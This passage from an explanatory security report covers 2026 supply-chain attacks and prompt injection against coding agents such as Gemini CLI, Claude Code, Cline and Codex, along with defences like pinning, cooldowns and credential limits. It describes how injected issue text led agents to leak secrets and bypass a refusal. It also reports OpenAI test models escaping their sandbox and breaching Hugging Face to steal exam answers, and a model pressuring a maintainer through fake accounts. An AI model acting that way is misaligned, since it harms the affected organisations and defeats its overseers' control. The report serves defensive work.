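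Wiz advises companies to assume that an injection will succeed whenever an attacker controls the input. Models do refuse many injected instructions, but the assumption is a sensible rule for deciding what an agent may access, because the attacker needs only one success.

### Gemini CLI: a list of safe commands that did nothing

In April 2026, Google fixed two flaws in its coding agent, Gemini CLI. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reproduces Google's advisory, which gives the two flaws a joint severity score of 10.0, the maximum.

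A project could give Gemini CLI, an AI agent, a short list of permitted commands, such as one that only prints text. Pipelines run the agent in a mode that approves every action automatically, because nobody is there to click "yes". In that mode, a flaw made Gemini CLI ignore the details of the list, so it could run any command. An attacker who injected instructions through an issue could then search the machine for secrets.

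The other flaw required a malicious settings file, which an attacker could include in a proposed code change. Gemini CLI automatically trusted the settings in whatever folder it was working on, so the file could make it run the attacker's commands. CVE-2026-12537 seems to refer only to this flaw, because INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a crafted settings file and doesn't mention issues. INCIBE lists a score of 10.0 on the newest version of the severity scale and 7.8 on an older one.

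Google tried to keep the pipeline's secrets from the agent by running the agent's commands in a process with a cleaned copy of the settings, but that process could still read the originals from its parent process, according to Witts (2026) in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes how its researchers started with a public issue and gained editor access to a Google Cloud project, which allows changes to most of the project's contents.

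Since version 0.39.1, Gemini CLI enforces the list of commands in automatic mode and ignores a folder's settings unless the project has marked the folder as trusted. Google's GitHub component normally fetches the newest Gemini CLI, so many projects got the fix without doing anything. Projects that had pinned an older version had to update it themselves, because pinning blocks security fixes as well as poisoned releases.

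### Claude Code: three repairs in a row

Meged found three flaws in Claude Code Action, each after Anthropic had fixed the previous one. All three could be exploited in Anthropic's own repository with the default settings, so they did not depend on a customer's configuration mistake.

Claude Code checked commands for suspicious characters, but one approved command had an ordinary-looking option that could start another program. Anthropic then removed most commands from the approved list. Some commands that only read files still needed no approval, and a few of them could open files outside the project, including a file that held the pipeline's secrets. According to the notes on the talk, Anthropic first replied that it had never meant the restriction to project files as a security barrier. After Meged showed that the secrets could end up in the pipeline's public report, Anthropic blocked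 that leak.

The third flaw, CVE-2026-54316, gave attackers another way to get a secret out. Claude Code normally asks permission before it opens an unfamiliar web address, but it made an exception for about 98 well-known sites so that it could read documentation unattended. One was Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model and see how often others have downloaded it. An attacker could tell the agent to visit the attacker's own pages there in a pattern that represented the secret, without any single visit containing anything that looked stolen. The attacker could then read the pattern from the download counts.

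GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), which carries the advisory text, reports that Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163 and that users with automatic updates already have the fix. Sources disagree about how severe the flaw is. GitLab rates it 6.5 and OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) rates it 6.0 on a newer scale, both medium, while Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) lists it as critical, at 9.1.

GitLab calculated its score on the assumption that a user has to do something before the attack works. That may not be true in an unattended pipeline, and the same formula gives 7.5 without this assumption. Wiz's score is higher, presumably because it includes further harm, such as changes to data, but the advisory describes only the theft of information.

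Microsoft's researchers reached the same secrets through the tool Claude uses to read files. Anthropic had removed secrets from the environment in which Claude ran commands, but that tool worked outside it. In a lab test, the researchers got Claude to print its own API key in a slightly altered form, which bypassed both Claude's refusal to reveal keys and GitHub's automatic scanner. Microsoft reported this on April 29, and Anthropic blocked access to the files containing the secrets six days later.

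### A real attack on Cline

Researchers demonstrated those flaws on test systems or the makers' own repositories. Cline, another coding agent, appears to have suffered a real attack of this kind. On February 9, 2026, the researcher Adnan Khan described how an attacker could compromise Cline's release process by planting text in an issue read by its issue-sorting bot. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that someone exploited the same flaw eight days later to publish an unauthorized version of Cline on npm.

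Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) confirms that the intruder used a compromised npm token and that the release was available for about eight hours. The release installed OpenClaw, the agent whose skill marketplace attackers had filled with malware, on the machines of users who updated. Cline points out that OpenClaw is a legitimate program and that the release contained no malicious code. However, the intruder could have installed a credential stealer just as easily.

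### How permissions limit the damage

Microsoft recommends the Agents Rule of Two, under which a pipeline agent should have at most two of three abilities: reading text from strangers, reaching secrets or sensitive systems, and changing things or sending information out.

The recipe app's agent has to read and label issues written by strangers, so it should not have access to any secrets. An injected instruction could then make it apply the wrong label, which a maintainer can correct in seconds. If the maintainers also want an agent that can publish new versions, that agent should read only what they write.

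The rule is harder to follow than it looks because an agent usually needs a key to contact the model, and Microsoft's researchers extracted that key. The download counts also show that an agent that can only read web pages may still be able to send information out. Microsoft therefore also recommends a separate key for each workflow, with as few permissions as possible, and alerts for unusual use.

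Dividing work between two agents helps only if the first can't influence the second. OpenAI split a workflow that looked for duplicate issues about its coding agent, Codex, into two stages. The first read text written by strangers, and the second had the credential to apply a label. Because both used the same folder, an attacker could get the first stage to leave a file of instructions there, which the second would follow as if they came from OpenAI.

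According to Witts, OpenAI completely separated the two stages. In November, however, *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) described another series of flaws. It began with prompt injection in the workflow that labels Codex's issues and continued through an altered pipeline cache, as in the TanStack attack, toward the Codex package on npm.

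A project can also let only its maintainers start the agent. This is a strong defense, but it defeats the purpose of a bot meant to sort strangers' issues without a maintainer's help.

### Does AI-assisted bug finding help defenders or attackers?

AI systems can help both attackers and defenders find these flaws, and there is little published evidence about which side gains more. Microsoft's researchers first gave a leading AI model access to a machine running Claude Code Action, but not to the source code, and it found nothing useful in an hour. They found the flaw after they gave the model the code, told it where to look and tested its ideas themselves.

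The trial lasted only an hour, and the researchers added the code and human guidance at the same time. If the code made the difference, a company that checks its own private software has an advantage over outsiders. Attackers have the same code if the project is open source or if the code has leaked, as Claude Code's did.

Automated agents may let attackers gain more from simple mistakes. The agent that got into WorkOS needed only an open address and a predictable credential. A mistake like that might once have gone unnoticed for years because nobody looked, but an automated agent can try many addresses. WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) warns that such agents increase the speed and scale of attacks on exposed applications. A company can search its own systems the same way first, and unlike an intruder, it knows where most of them are.

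AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* (2026) demonstrates that text scattered through a library's source code can hijack Claude Code or Codex while the agent is checking the library for security problems, and make the agent run commands on the user's machine. The attack worked when the agents were in modes that approve actions without asking the user. A company can still have an agent inspect an unfamiliar library, but should do so on an isolated machine with no valuable credentials.

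## How common and how fast are these attacks?

Verizon, an American telecoms company, publishes a yearly study of data breaches in all industries, and its figures on breaches through suppliers are widely quoted. Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026) reports that 48% of confirmed breaches in the 2026 edition involved a third party. The share was 30% in the 2025 edition and 15% the year before, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025).

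The 60% in the headline is the growth in the share of breaches that came through suppliers, from 30% to 48%, not growth in the number of those breaches. Suppose a study covered 100 breaches one year, 30 of them through suppliers, and 60 the next, 29 of them through suppliers. The share would rise from 30% to 48% even though the number of supplier breaches fell slightly.

"Third party" is also a broad category. Tech.co's *Verizon Study* lists suppliers, vendors, hosting partners and outside IT support as third parties. A dentist whose IT firm loses patient records would count, as would a company that lost customer records through Drift.

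The 2026 edition uses data from 2025 (Verizon, 2026), so it does not include the later attacks on LiteLLM, Braintrust or Fireworks. It does cover the Drift thefts, which may have affected more than 700 organizations. If Verizon counted each organization as a separate breach, this one campaign could explain a noticeable part of the increase.

An AI company can't use these percentages to estimate its chance of a breach this year, because they cover only companies that were breached. The same limit applies to the known cases at AI companies.

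Counts of malicious packages measure how much attackers upload, which may have little to do with harm. One npm campaign that Sonatype tracked in August 2026 involved about 800 malicious packages. The March attack on LiteLLM used only two malicious versions of one package, but PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of them.

### LiteLLM: exposure and harm

In August 2026, the threat intelligence company CloudSEK estimated that the March attack on LiteLLM had exposed more than 2,500 organizations and 434,000 build pipelines. SecurityWeek quotes CloudSEK's warning that these figures "describe reconstructed exposure" and don't prove that attackers got into every one of those organizations.

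A secret is exposed if the malware could have copied it. For example, if a bakery's cloud password was in the stolen files, that password was exposed. But if the bakery changed the password before anyone used it, the thieves gained nothing from it.

Other publications often dropped the distinction. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the attack as "impacting" all the organizations and pipelines. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) uses the same word in its headline, although the article repeats CloudSEK's warning.

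The figure of 434,000 pipelines is probably wrong even as a measure of exposure, because it appears to be a count of files. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that Hudson Rock, another security company, found 433,909 files in an archive of the stolen material. Only 118,829 of them were copies of data from build machines, and Hudson Rock linked these to 2,488 business domains.

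It is also more than three times the number of downloads PyPI counted. Several pipelines can share one downloaded copy, but sharing on that scale seems unlikely. Even 118,829 may be too high, because a pipeline that ran ten times that morning could have left ten sets of data.

TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* puts the whole collection at 195 terabytes. That would be about 1.6 gigabytes per download, far more than keys and settings normally take up. The collection may include data from other break-ins, or the figure may be wrong.

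Researchers linked the files to organizations through email addresses, domains and server names. This method can count a company that never installed LiteLLM, since a freelance programmer's laptop might hold a login for a client's server. But CPO Magazine notes that some of the leaked credentials contained no such clues, so their owners may be missing from the count.

Mercor is one of the few organizations to have publicly confirmed a breach through the March release. Others may have been breached without noticing. METR took three weeks to notice that someone was using its key, and Uber's alerts never went off. A company that does notice a breach may choose not to disclose it, or may not know which supplier lost the stolen key.

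Exposure can also lead to harm much later. TechRadar reports that the researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the leaked LiteLLM keys nearly five months after the attack and found that they still worked, although the organization concerned insisted it had replaced them. The true number of victims is probably between the handful that have confirmed a breach and CloudSEK's 2,500, but that range is too wide to be very useful.

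### Fifty suppliers, one weak component

Suppose an AI startup has 50 suppliers, and each has a 1% chance of a breach in any given year. Suppose too that the breaches are independent, so a breach at one supplier doesn't make a breach at another more likely. The chance that a single supplier gets through the year safely is 0.99, and the chance that all 50 do is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 60.5%. The chance of at least one breach is therefore:

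1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39.5%

Now suppose the 50 suppliers can be breached only through one component they all use, such as a security scanner, and attackers have a 1% chance of poisoning it each year. The startup's chance of having any supplier breached falls from 39.5% to 1%, but a breach would hit all 50 at once.

The expected number of breaches is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 a year in both cases, but the startup's security team would have very different work to do. With independent suppliers, the chance of three or more breaches in one year is only about 1.4%. With the shared component, the team would usually have no breaches to handle, but might in a single week have to replace the credentials it had given to all 50 suppliers.

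A shared weakness is also easy to miss in past records. Someone who watched those 50 suppliers for ten years would have about a 90% chance of seeing no breaches, and might conclude that they were unusually secure.

Real suppliers fall somewhere between these two cases, since many share a cloud host or a popular package but also make their own mistakes. The 1% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. At 3% a year, the chance of at least one breach among 50 independent suppliers would be 78%.

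### ARTEX: from testing tool to attackers' tool

ARTEX automates penetration testing, in which companies pay testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. The operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. A GitHub user called Autumn-27 published ARTEX on July 26, 2026 (Zorz, 2026, *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months*). The agent that got into WorkOS was a researcher's copy of ARTEX.

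Attackers were using ARTEX by August. On October 7, the security company CrowdStrike reported that somebody, probably a criminal after money, had used it to breach a South Korean finance company. ARTEX's author denied any involvement and closed the source code, but people had already made more than 12,000 copies of the project on GitHub. Many of them may have been curious programmers or security staff rather than attackers.

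ARTEX works with any language model. An FBI alert quoted in Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) says attackers mostly run it with Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. These models are cheap and capable, and the FBI saw no sign that they refused work that attackers described as penetration testing.

Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used ARTEX to speed up methods they already used, such as searching networks and attacking passwords. CrowdStrike found that one group, which it calls Vapor Panda, used the tool against more than 200 organizations in 11 days. A person still directed the agents at important points.

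Some attackers used AI agents to look for credentials that developers had accidentally published. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes agents that searched GitHub for the secrets that applications use to identify themselves to Microsoft's cloud, then used those that still worked to get into the organizations that owned them. Zorz reports that the stolen data included API keys for AI services. One agent was taking data within five minutes of starting its search.

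Other tools of this kind are similarly fast. Decipher recounts Microsoft's analysis of an intrusion at an internet provider, where an attacker used a program called CyberStrikeAI. The attacker was reading subscriber records within seven minutes of the first command that investigators recovered, and had placed malicious files on three more servers within 13 minutes. When the provider's network blocked outgoing connections, the program set up a route through another server. These times exclude any preparation before that first command, which could have taken days.

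### ConnectWise, October 2026

ConnectWise sells software to companies that manage IT for other businesses. Its Cloud Backup product copies customers' email and files from Microsoft 365. To do this, it needs standing permission to access each customer's tenant, which is that organization's separate area of Microsoft 365.

Just before the ConnectWise attack, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 and considers aligned with the Chinese state had tried a cruder method called password spraying. The attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts, so that no account has enough failed logins to be locked. In the four days to October 14, the group targeted 327 accounts at eight organizations. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, reports that it made more than 151,000 failed attempts and didn't get in.

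The next day the group took control of the identities of several ConnectWise cloud applications, including Cloud Backup, and used them to sign in to customers' tenants. As in the Drift thefts, the customers had already approved the applications, so the attackers didn't need anybody's password. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*, reports that ConnectWise noticed suspicious activity on October 15, discovered the misuse of its applications on October 17 and took several services offline.

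According to Microsoft, ARTEX let the group try to enter more than 2,250 tenants at a rate of 2,900 attempts a minute, which is fast enough to try every tenant once in under 50 seconds. But Microsoft gives the same figure as the peak rate of the failed password attack, so it's unclear whether the group reached that speed twice. A peak rate can also be far above the average, as it was in the password attack, which averaged about 26 attempts a minute over its four days.

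The number of tenants is a count of attempts. Kapko notes that Microsoft didn't say how many customers the group had compromised, and that a successful sign-in doesn't necessarily mean the group took data. The headline of Rojas (2026), *A password spray hit 2,250 Microsoft 365 tenants*, combines the two attacks, although the password spray involved only eight organizations. The article's summary also says that the group breached all 2,250.

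Huntress, a security company that protects many small businesses, saw sign-in activity at more than 1,000 tenants, with more than 300 apparent successes. In some of those 300 cases, the ConnectWise application wasn't present, so the attackers may have gained nothing (Burke, 2026, *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI*).

The number of lasting break-ins may never be known. In some tenants, the attackers added their own credentials to other applications, and those credentials keep working after ConnectWise repairs its own application. Dustin Bolander, who runs an IT management company and insures others like it, told Burke that some victims still don't realize attackers got in. He sells a platform for managing Microsoft 365, but his point about hidden access matches Microsoft's findings.

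Coker reports that Storm-0940 often gained privileged access to an organization's cloud less than three hours after first targeting it. At that speed, an attack that starts at eleven on a Saturday night can succeed before anyone is awake to read the alert.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

The AI-driven intrusion at Hugging Face began accidentally during a test at OpenAI. OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. It had deliberately made the models less likely to refuse such work.

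The test environment had no direct internet access. The models could only install packages through Artifactory, a program that keeps local copies of packages from public registries. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to move through the company's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers to the exercises.

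Hugging Face traces the break-in to a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in how the site processes datasets, which let the AI agents run code on one of its machines. From there they collected cloud credentials and moved into several groups of internal servers over a weekend. They took test answers from the company's live database so they could cheat on the test.

Hugging Face recovered more than 17,000 recorded events. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives a total of about 17,600 actions over roughly four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. The totals may differ because Dubach's includes the time inside OpenAI's network.

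Hugging Face detected the attack partly with its own AI tools, and used AI agents to reconstruct the events in hours instead of the usual days. Leading commercial models refused the requests because the records were full of attack commands, so the company ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own machines. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes, including at weekends.

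OpenAI never released the prototype, so criminals could not have used the same combination of models. The incident is therefore better evidence of AI's capabilities than of what attackers commonly do. In a UK AI Security Institute test the same month, a model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

### Do most attacks still start with stolen credentials?

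Skeptics think the attention to AI distracts from more ordinary causes. In *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026), Selena Larson, a researcher at the security company Proofpoint, sees little evidence that AI has made attacks more sophisticated. She says that relying on it has led attackers to make many mistakes.

A similar debate followed a series of breaches in Japan in September and October 2026. Investigators confirmed that attackers had used ARTEX against Japanese companies, and eight of the targets had already announced breaches. ＠IT's *日本企業が「サイバー攻撃はAIのせい」にして目を背ける“本当の原因”* (2026) interviewed Japanese security experts, who said attackers were getting in the same ways as before. One, Motoki Nishio, said credentials for almost all the victims had been on sale shortly beforehand.

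Toshio Nawa warned that more reports don't necessarily mean more attacks. Some companies were announcing older breaches they had only just discovered, and a break-in at one contractor can lead several of its customers to make announcements. But Takayuki Sugiura thought AI agents had become better at breaking in than the average security engineer.

eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* reports Verizon's finding that 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software flaw and 13% with the misuse of credentials. Software flaws were the most common starting point for the first time in the study's 19 years. These figures don't support the claim that most breaches begin with stolen credentials. But they count only the first step of each breach, so an attacker who gets in through a flaw and then steals an administrator's password counts under flaws, although the password may enable most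 of the damage.

The skeptics have a stronger case about the attacks that used ARTEX, because a leaked secret on GitHub and a backup application with too much access were dangerous long before AI agents existed. The Hugging Face intrusion is the clearest exception, because the models found previously unknown flaws, though they also used stolen credentials.

Speed matters even when attackers get in by ordinary means. If a programmer publishes a key by mistake and revokes it an hour later, a person searching GitHub by hand might well have missed it. The agent that Microsoft observed would have needed only five minutes to find the key and steal the data.

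## Which technical defences stop which attacks?

An attacker who can find and use a leaked key within five minutes leaves little time to react. The defences that would have worked best against the poisoned packages of 2026, such as refusing to install a package published an hour ago, don't need anyone to notice the attack. Such rules would not have helped Mixpanel or Fireworks, where credentials and stored data were the weak points.

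### Pinning to a fingerprint

Developers can pin their packages by listing the exact version and hash of each one in a lock file. A hash is a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the package. If a museum pins the packages for its ticket website, the installer checks each download against the list and stops if one doesn't match.

In March, pinning protected people who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, but in October the image itself was infected. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the labels "latest" and "main-latest" pointed to infected images, as did "main-stable", which a cautious user might well have picked.

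LiteLLM froze its numbered Docker labels after March, according to Dholakia in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*. That prevents anyone from redirecting an old version number, as the attackers did with Trivy's. A label such as "latest" has to move to each new release, so people using it would have stayed on the older image only if they had specified that image by its fingerprint.

A lock file doesn't control what other programs on the same laptop install. FutureSearch's engineer, for example, got the poisoned LiteLLM through an editor plugin. Developers also have to update their pinned versions from time to time. If someone does so during an attack, the lock file records the malware's fingerprint, and the installer then delivers that malware to the whole team.

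### Waiting periods

An installer with a waiting period ignores any package version published too recently. Willison (2026) reports in *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* that pnpm and Yarn, two popular installers for JavaScript packages, added this option in September 2025. GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates to developers, now waits three days by default (Willison quotes the announcement).

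William Woodruff, a programmer who argued for waiting periods in November 2025, examined ten past attacks. In eight of them, attackers had a window of less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have blocked those eight (Nesbitt, 2026, *Package Managers Need to Cool Down*). The blogger insanitybit (2025), who is critical of the idea, quotes Woodruff's own warning that this is a "very small sample". The sample also includes only detected attacks, so it probably makes detection look faster than it is.

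A one-day wait would have blocked the malicious packages in both LiteLLM attacks and the Axios attack, which were all online for less than three hours. TanStack's malicious packages were discovered after 20 minutes but stayed available for longer, because npm doesn't let maintainers withdraw a package that others depend on. The maintainers had to ask npm's staff to remove them, which added hours of delay, according to TanStack's *Postmortem*. Even so, OpenAI says its planned settings would have prevented the download.

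In *Dependency cooldowns*, Schneider agrees about Axios and the March LiteLLM attack but says Trivy was different. Trivy's attackers redirected existing version labels, so a tool that checked only the age of the version number would not have flagged the change.

Datadog Security Labs calls 12 hours an aggressive minimum and says the usual advice is one week. Even a week would probably have been too short to stop postmark-mcp, the tool server that copied people's emails.

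The setting also has to apply to everything that installs packages, including editor plugins and coding agents. A machine-wide rule, or a company-run copy of the registry that holds back new versions, is harder to bypass by accident.

### Urgent fixes and free riders

Waiting delays security fixes. A week is far too long if criminals are already exploiting a flaw in a hospital's booking system. A participant in the forum discussion *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* believes that Dependabot exempts security updates for this reason. Another fears that attackers will then target the exempt releases. The exemption is safer if it relies on an independent vulnerability database rather than the maintainer's own description of the release.

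LiteLLM (2026) argues that publishing a fix can increase the danger, because attackers with AI agents can use it to work out how to exploit the flaw before users upgrade. It plans a private registry that will provide fixes for the most severe flaws before their public release. This protects customers with access, but once a fix is public, everyone else still has to upgrade before attackers exploit the flaw.

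Delaying updates can also cause less serious problems. After discovering the March attack, FutureSearch began staying a release or two behind on LiteLLM. The company reports that it later deployed an old version with a bug that affected its billing, which LiteLLM's developers had fixed three weeks earlier. A one-week waiting period would have let the fix through, so the problem came from habitually staying releases behind rather than from waiting periods in general.

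The other objection is that waiting works only if somebody else finds the malware first. Paterson makes this argument in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, and the March attack supports it. The malware came to light because it froze the laptop of someone who had just installed it, which would have happened a week later if everybody had waited a week.

But defenders can sometimes detect an attack without waiting for a victim. According to Datadog Security Labs, scanning tools such as GuardDog can detect malicious packages, though only if they have rules for the signs a particular attack leaves. Outside researchers also caught the TanStack and October LiteLLM attacks quickly. Detection may not always be so fast. TanStack admits it was lucky that the malware broke its tests and reused a published script, which made the attack easier to spot. Datadog also warns that attackers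 may write malware that stays inactive until the waiting period has passed.

Paterson would rather have the registry hold every new release for a few days before anyone can install it. During that time, the registry could notify all of the project's maintainers, who would recognize a release they hadn't made. A stolen publishing credential would then be much less useful to an attacker. The registry would still need a fast route for urgent fixes, and attackers would try to use it.

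### Component lists

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, lists the components in a piece of software, including the packages that other packages bring in. After an attack, a company can use the list to check whether it has the compromised version and where, but an SBOM doesn't block attacks.

For example, after the Axios attack, a travel agency that had never heard of "plain-crypto-js" could have searched its lists of software components for that name and found the affected applications in minutes. Without the lists, its staff would have had to inspect each application while the attackers might already be using the agency's credentials.

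A component list helps only with the software it covers. Trivy was a tool in LiteLLM's pipeline, not part of LiteLLM itself, so an ordinary component list for LiteLLM would probably have omitted it. A list for a company's products would also miss a plugin in an employee's code editor. A list from last month can't show that a pipeline fetched a poisoned version this morning and discarded it after the job ended, as OpenAI's signing pipeline could have done with Axios.

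### Short-lived credentials and attestations

Trusted publishing replaces a project's permanent publishing token with temporary ones, which leaves attackers less to steal. But TanStack's attackers got around it by running their code inside the pipeline. TanStack points out that nobody reviews each release under this system. Once a project has set up trusted publishing, any code that runs in the authorised part of its pipeline can request a token and publish.

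A project can reduce this risk by letting only the final publishing step request a token. Malicious code in the steps that download packages and run tests then has no token to steal, although it could still add malware to the files that the final step publishes.

An installer that rejected any release without a provenance attestation, the signed record of a package's origin, would have blocked the malicious versions of Axios. AutoDoc Security Notes explains that genuine Axios releases came through a verified pipeline, while the attackers uploaded theirs by hand with a stolen token and so had no attestation.

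TanStack's malicious packages would have passed the same check, because they had come from TanStack's release pipeline. An attestation does not show what the code does or who had altered the pipeline's stored files that morning. But the check does stop an attacker who has only a stolen token, so the Axios case suggests that Borecraft (2026) goes too far in concluding that trust in build pipelines is now a way for attackers to get in and not a protection.

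### The SLSA levels

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public standard that grades how well a build process resists tampering. At build level 1, the publisher provides a record of how it built the package, but the record may be unsigned and easy to forge. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to create and sign the record, so a developer can't simply write a false one on a laptop. Level 3 requires the service to keep builds from influencing one another and to keep the signing key away from the project's own build steps.

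TanStack's pipeline lacked that isolation. SLSA's level 3 rules forbid one build from planting false entries in a cache that another build uses, which is what the attackers did. TanStack's developers had tried to separate the risky job by giving it read-only permission, but GitHub's cache used a different internal credential that this setting did not restrict. Checking the attestation's valid signature could not reveal this problem, so a customer who wants level 3 protection also has to ask how the pipeline works.

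### A second person's approval

Requiring two people to approve every release means that an attacker needs more than one stolen login. LiteLLM had such a rule, and it initially blocked the October attacker. Jensen and Wang (2026) report in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that the attacker first proposed the malicious change to the release pipeline through the normal process and couldn't get it approved. The attacker then used the organization owner's token to switch the protection off.

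GitHub treated that token as if it had already passed two-factor login, so it didn't require further proof before these sensitive changes. Approval is therefore much stronger if it requires a physical action, such as touching a hardware key, and if no single administrator can turn the rule off. LiteLLM's device in the office required a physical action, but a single administrator could still turn the rule off.

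Approval also adds little protection if the maintainer clicks "approve" on every release without checking what is in it. GitHub announced in December 2025 that it planned to let npm hold a release until a maintainer approves it with two-factor login. A small project may have only one maintainer, who would have to approve their own releases. Even that would have exposed the TanStack attack, because the maintainers hadn't started the malicious releases.

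### Signing models

Model signing applies code signing to trained models. The publisher's software calculates a fingerprint for every file in the model's folder and signs a list of the fingerprints. A user's computer can then check that nobody has changed, added or removed a file. The Open Source Security Foundation released the first full version of a free tool for this in April 2025.

In the fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, for example, the script that stole passwords would not have been on any list of files signed by OpenAI. But an attacker can also sign a malicious model under another name, so the user has to check whose signature it is. And if an attacker takes over the publisher's own release process, as at LiteLLM in October, the malicious release will have a genuine signature.

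### What the registries changed

npm introduced trusted publishing in July 2025 and cancelled its old permanent tokens that December. New tokens that can publish packages now expire within 90 days.

In June 2026, GitHub changed the component that downloads code into a pipeline. By default, it now refuses to fetch a stranger's code in the situations that attackers most often exploit, including pull_request_target. GitHub also applied the change to older versions. This default would have blocked the first step of the TanStack attack, which happened a month earlier. GitHub also describes a new delay that gives maintainers time to recover a hijacked account before anyone can use it in an attack.

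GitHub closed the route into the shared cache about six weeks after the attack, according to trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted*. TanStack had already stopped using pull_request_target, turned off its caches and pinned its pipeline components to fingerprints, as heise online's *After cyberattacks* reports.

PyPI already offered trusted publishing and attestations. In 2025 it began asking users to confirm by email when they use a six-digit code to log in from a new device. That year it also stopped trusting email addresses whose domains had expired, because a stranger could buy the domain and reset a maintainer's password. These changes protect accounts, but the people who attacked LiteLLM in March didn't need to log in because they already had a working publishing token.

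### Limiting what a stolen credential can do

LiteLLM's coding agents only needed to propose code changes. If their token had allowed nothing else, the October attacker could only have filed unwanted proposals, which a maintainer could have closed.

Expiry dates on credentials would also have helped. LiteLLM's master key leaked on May 27, and the attacker used it 136 days later. A 90-day limit would have disabled the key in August, even though the staff forgot to revoke it. Some of the credentials in Cursor's traces dated from 2025 and still worked in October 2026. Expiry does much less against an attacker who acts at once, like the one who took TanStack's token.

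A service can also accept a credential only from approved network addresses. Okta, which had connected Drift to its Salesforce account, reported in September 2025 that such a rule blocked the thieves when they tried a stolen token on that account. Hundreds of other Drift customers lost data. The rule is harder to apply to a supplier like Fireworks, whose rented machines may keep changing addresses. It also fails if the intruder sends requests from the supplier's own machines.

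Spending caps limit the bill when someone steals an AI key. Suppose a language school normally spends $300 a month on its chatbot and sets a cap of $500 with the model provider. A thief can then cost the school at most a few hundred dollars, but the chatbot will stop answering students once spending reaches the cap. Some providers' "budgets" only send a warning, so the school should check which kind it has.

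### Keeping secrets out of logs

Software often logs the requests it handles so that programmers can investigate faults, and these logs may include any API keys the requests carry. In March 2026, a few days before the poisoned release, LiteLLM reported a bug that put keys in its logs. Some customers' own safety filters returned the whole request, and LiteLLM logged it with the keys in readable form, so anybody with access to the logs could have copied them.

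A company can run its logs through a filter that replaces any text that looks like a key with asterisks. Such filters miss some credentials, since a database password can be an ordinary word. The traces Cursor shared with Fireworks still contained some credentials. It is safer not to record the parts of a request that normally carry keys, and to delete old logs when nobody needs them, so that a thief who gets the remaining logs has less to search.

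### Rotation that disables the old key

Rotating a stolen key means creating a new one and revoking the old one. Companies under pressure tend to do only the first, which restores a safe connection but lets the thief keep using the old key until somebody revokes it. Trying the old key after revoking it takes only a minute and shows whether the service rejects it.

A company also needs a complete list of what the attacker could have reached. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, ran the malicious TanStack packages on its build machines on May 11 and replaced every credential it thought was involved. It missed one, according to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026). Three days later, attackers used that credential to start copying all its code repositories. They then demanded a ransom, which the company refused to pay. No customer production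 systems were affected.

It is better to shut an intruder out before replacing keys. If the intruder can still read the place where a company stores its new keys, replacing them one by one hands over each new key, which may have happened at Trivy. In October, LiteLLM removed every member from its GitHub organization except one account it was sure of, and treated every credential it owned as stolen.

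Grafana Labs has since introduced a token broker, a service that issues each job a short-lived credential that gives access to only the code it needs. This leaves fewer permanent keys that someone could forget about.

### Blocking the way out

Malware that steals credentials has to send them somewhere, so a company can restrict its build machines to a short list of approved addresses, such as the package registry and its own servers. In both LiteLLM attacks, the malware sent the stolen data to an address that resembled one of LiteLLM's. A list of approved addresses would have blocked both transfers, while a list of known bad addresses would probably have missed them at first.

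The TanStack malware sent stolen data through the servers of Session, an encrypted messaging service. The attacker had no server of their own to shut down, so TanStack considers blocking Session's addresses the only network defence. A build machine doesn't need a messaging service, so restricting it to a short list of approved addresses would have worked here too. Office laptops are harder to restrict because staff visit new websites all day.

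Malware and AI models can still get out through an approved address. The TanStack malware published its packages through npm, which a release pipeline has to contact. In the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's models escaped through a flaw in the only program they were allowed to use for installing packages.

### Isolating builds and coding agents

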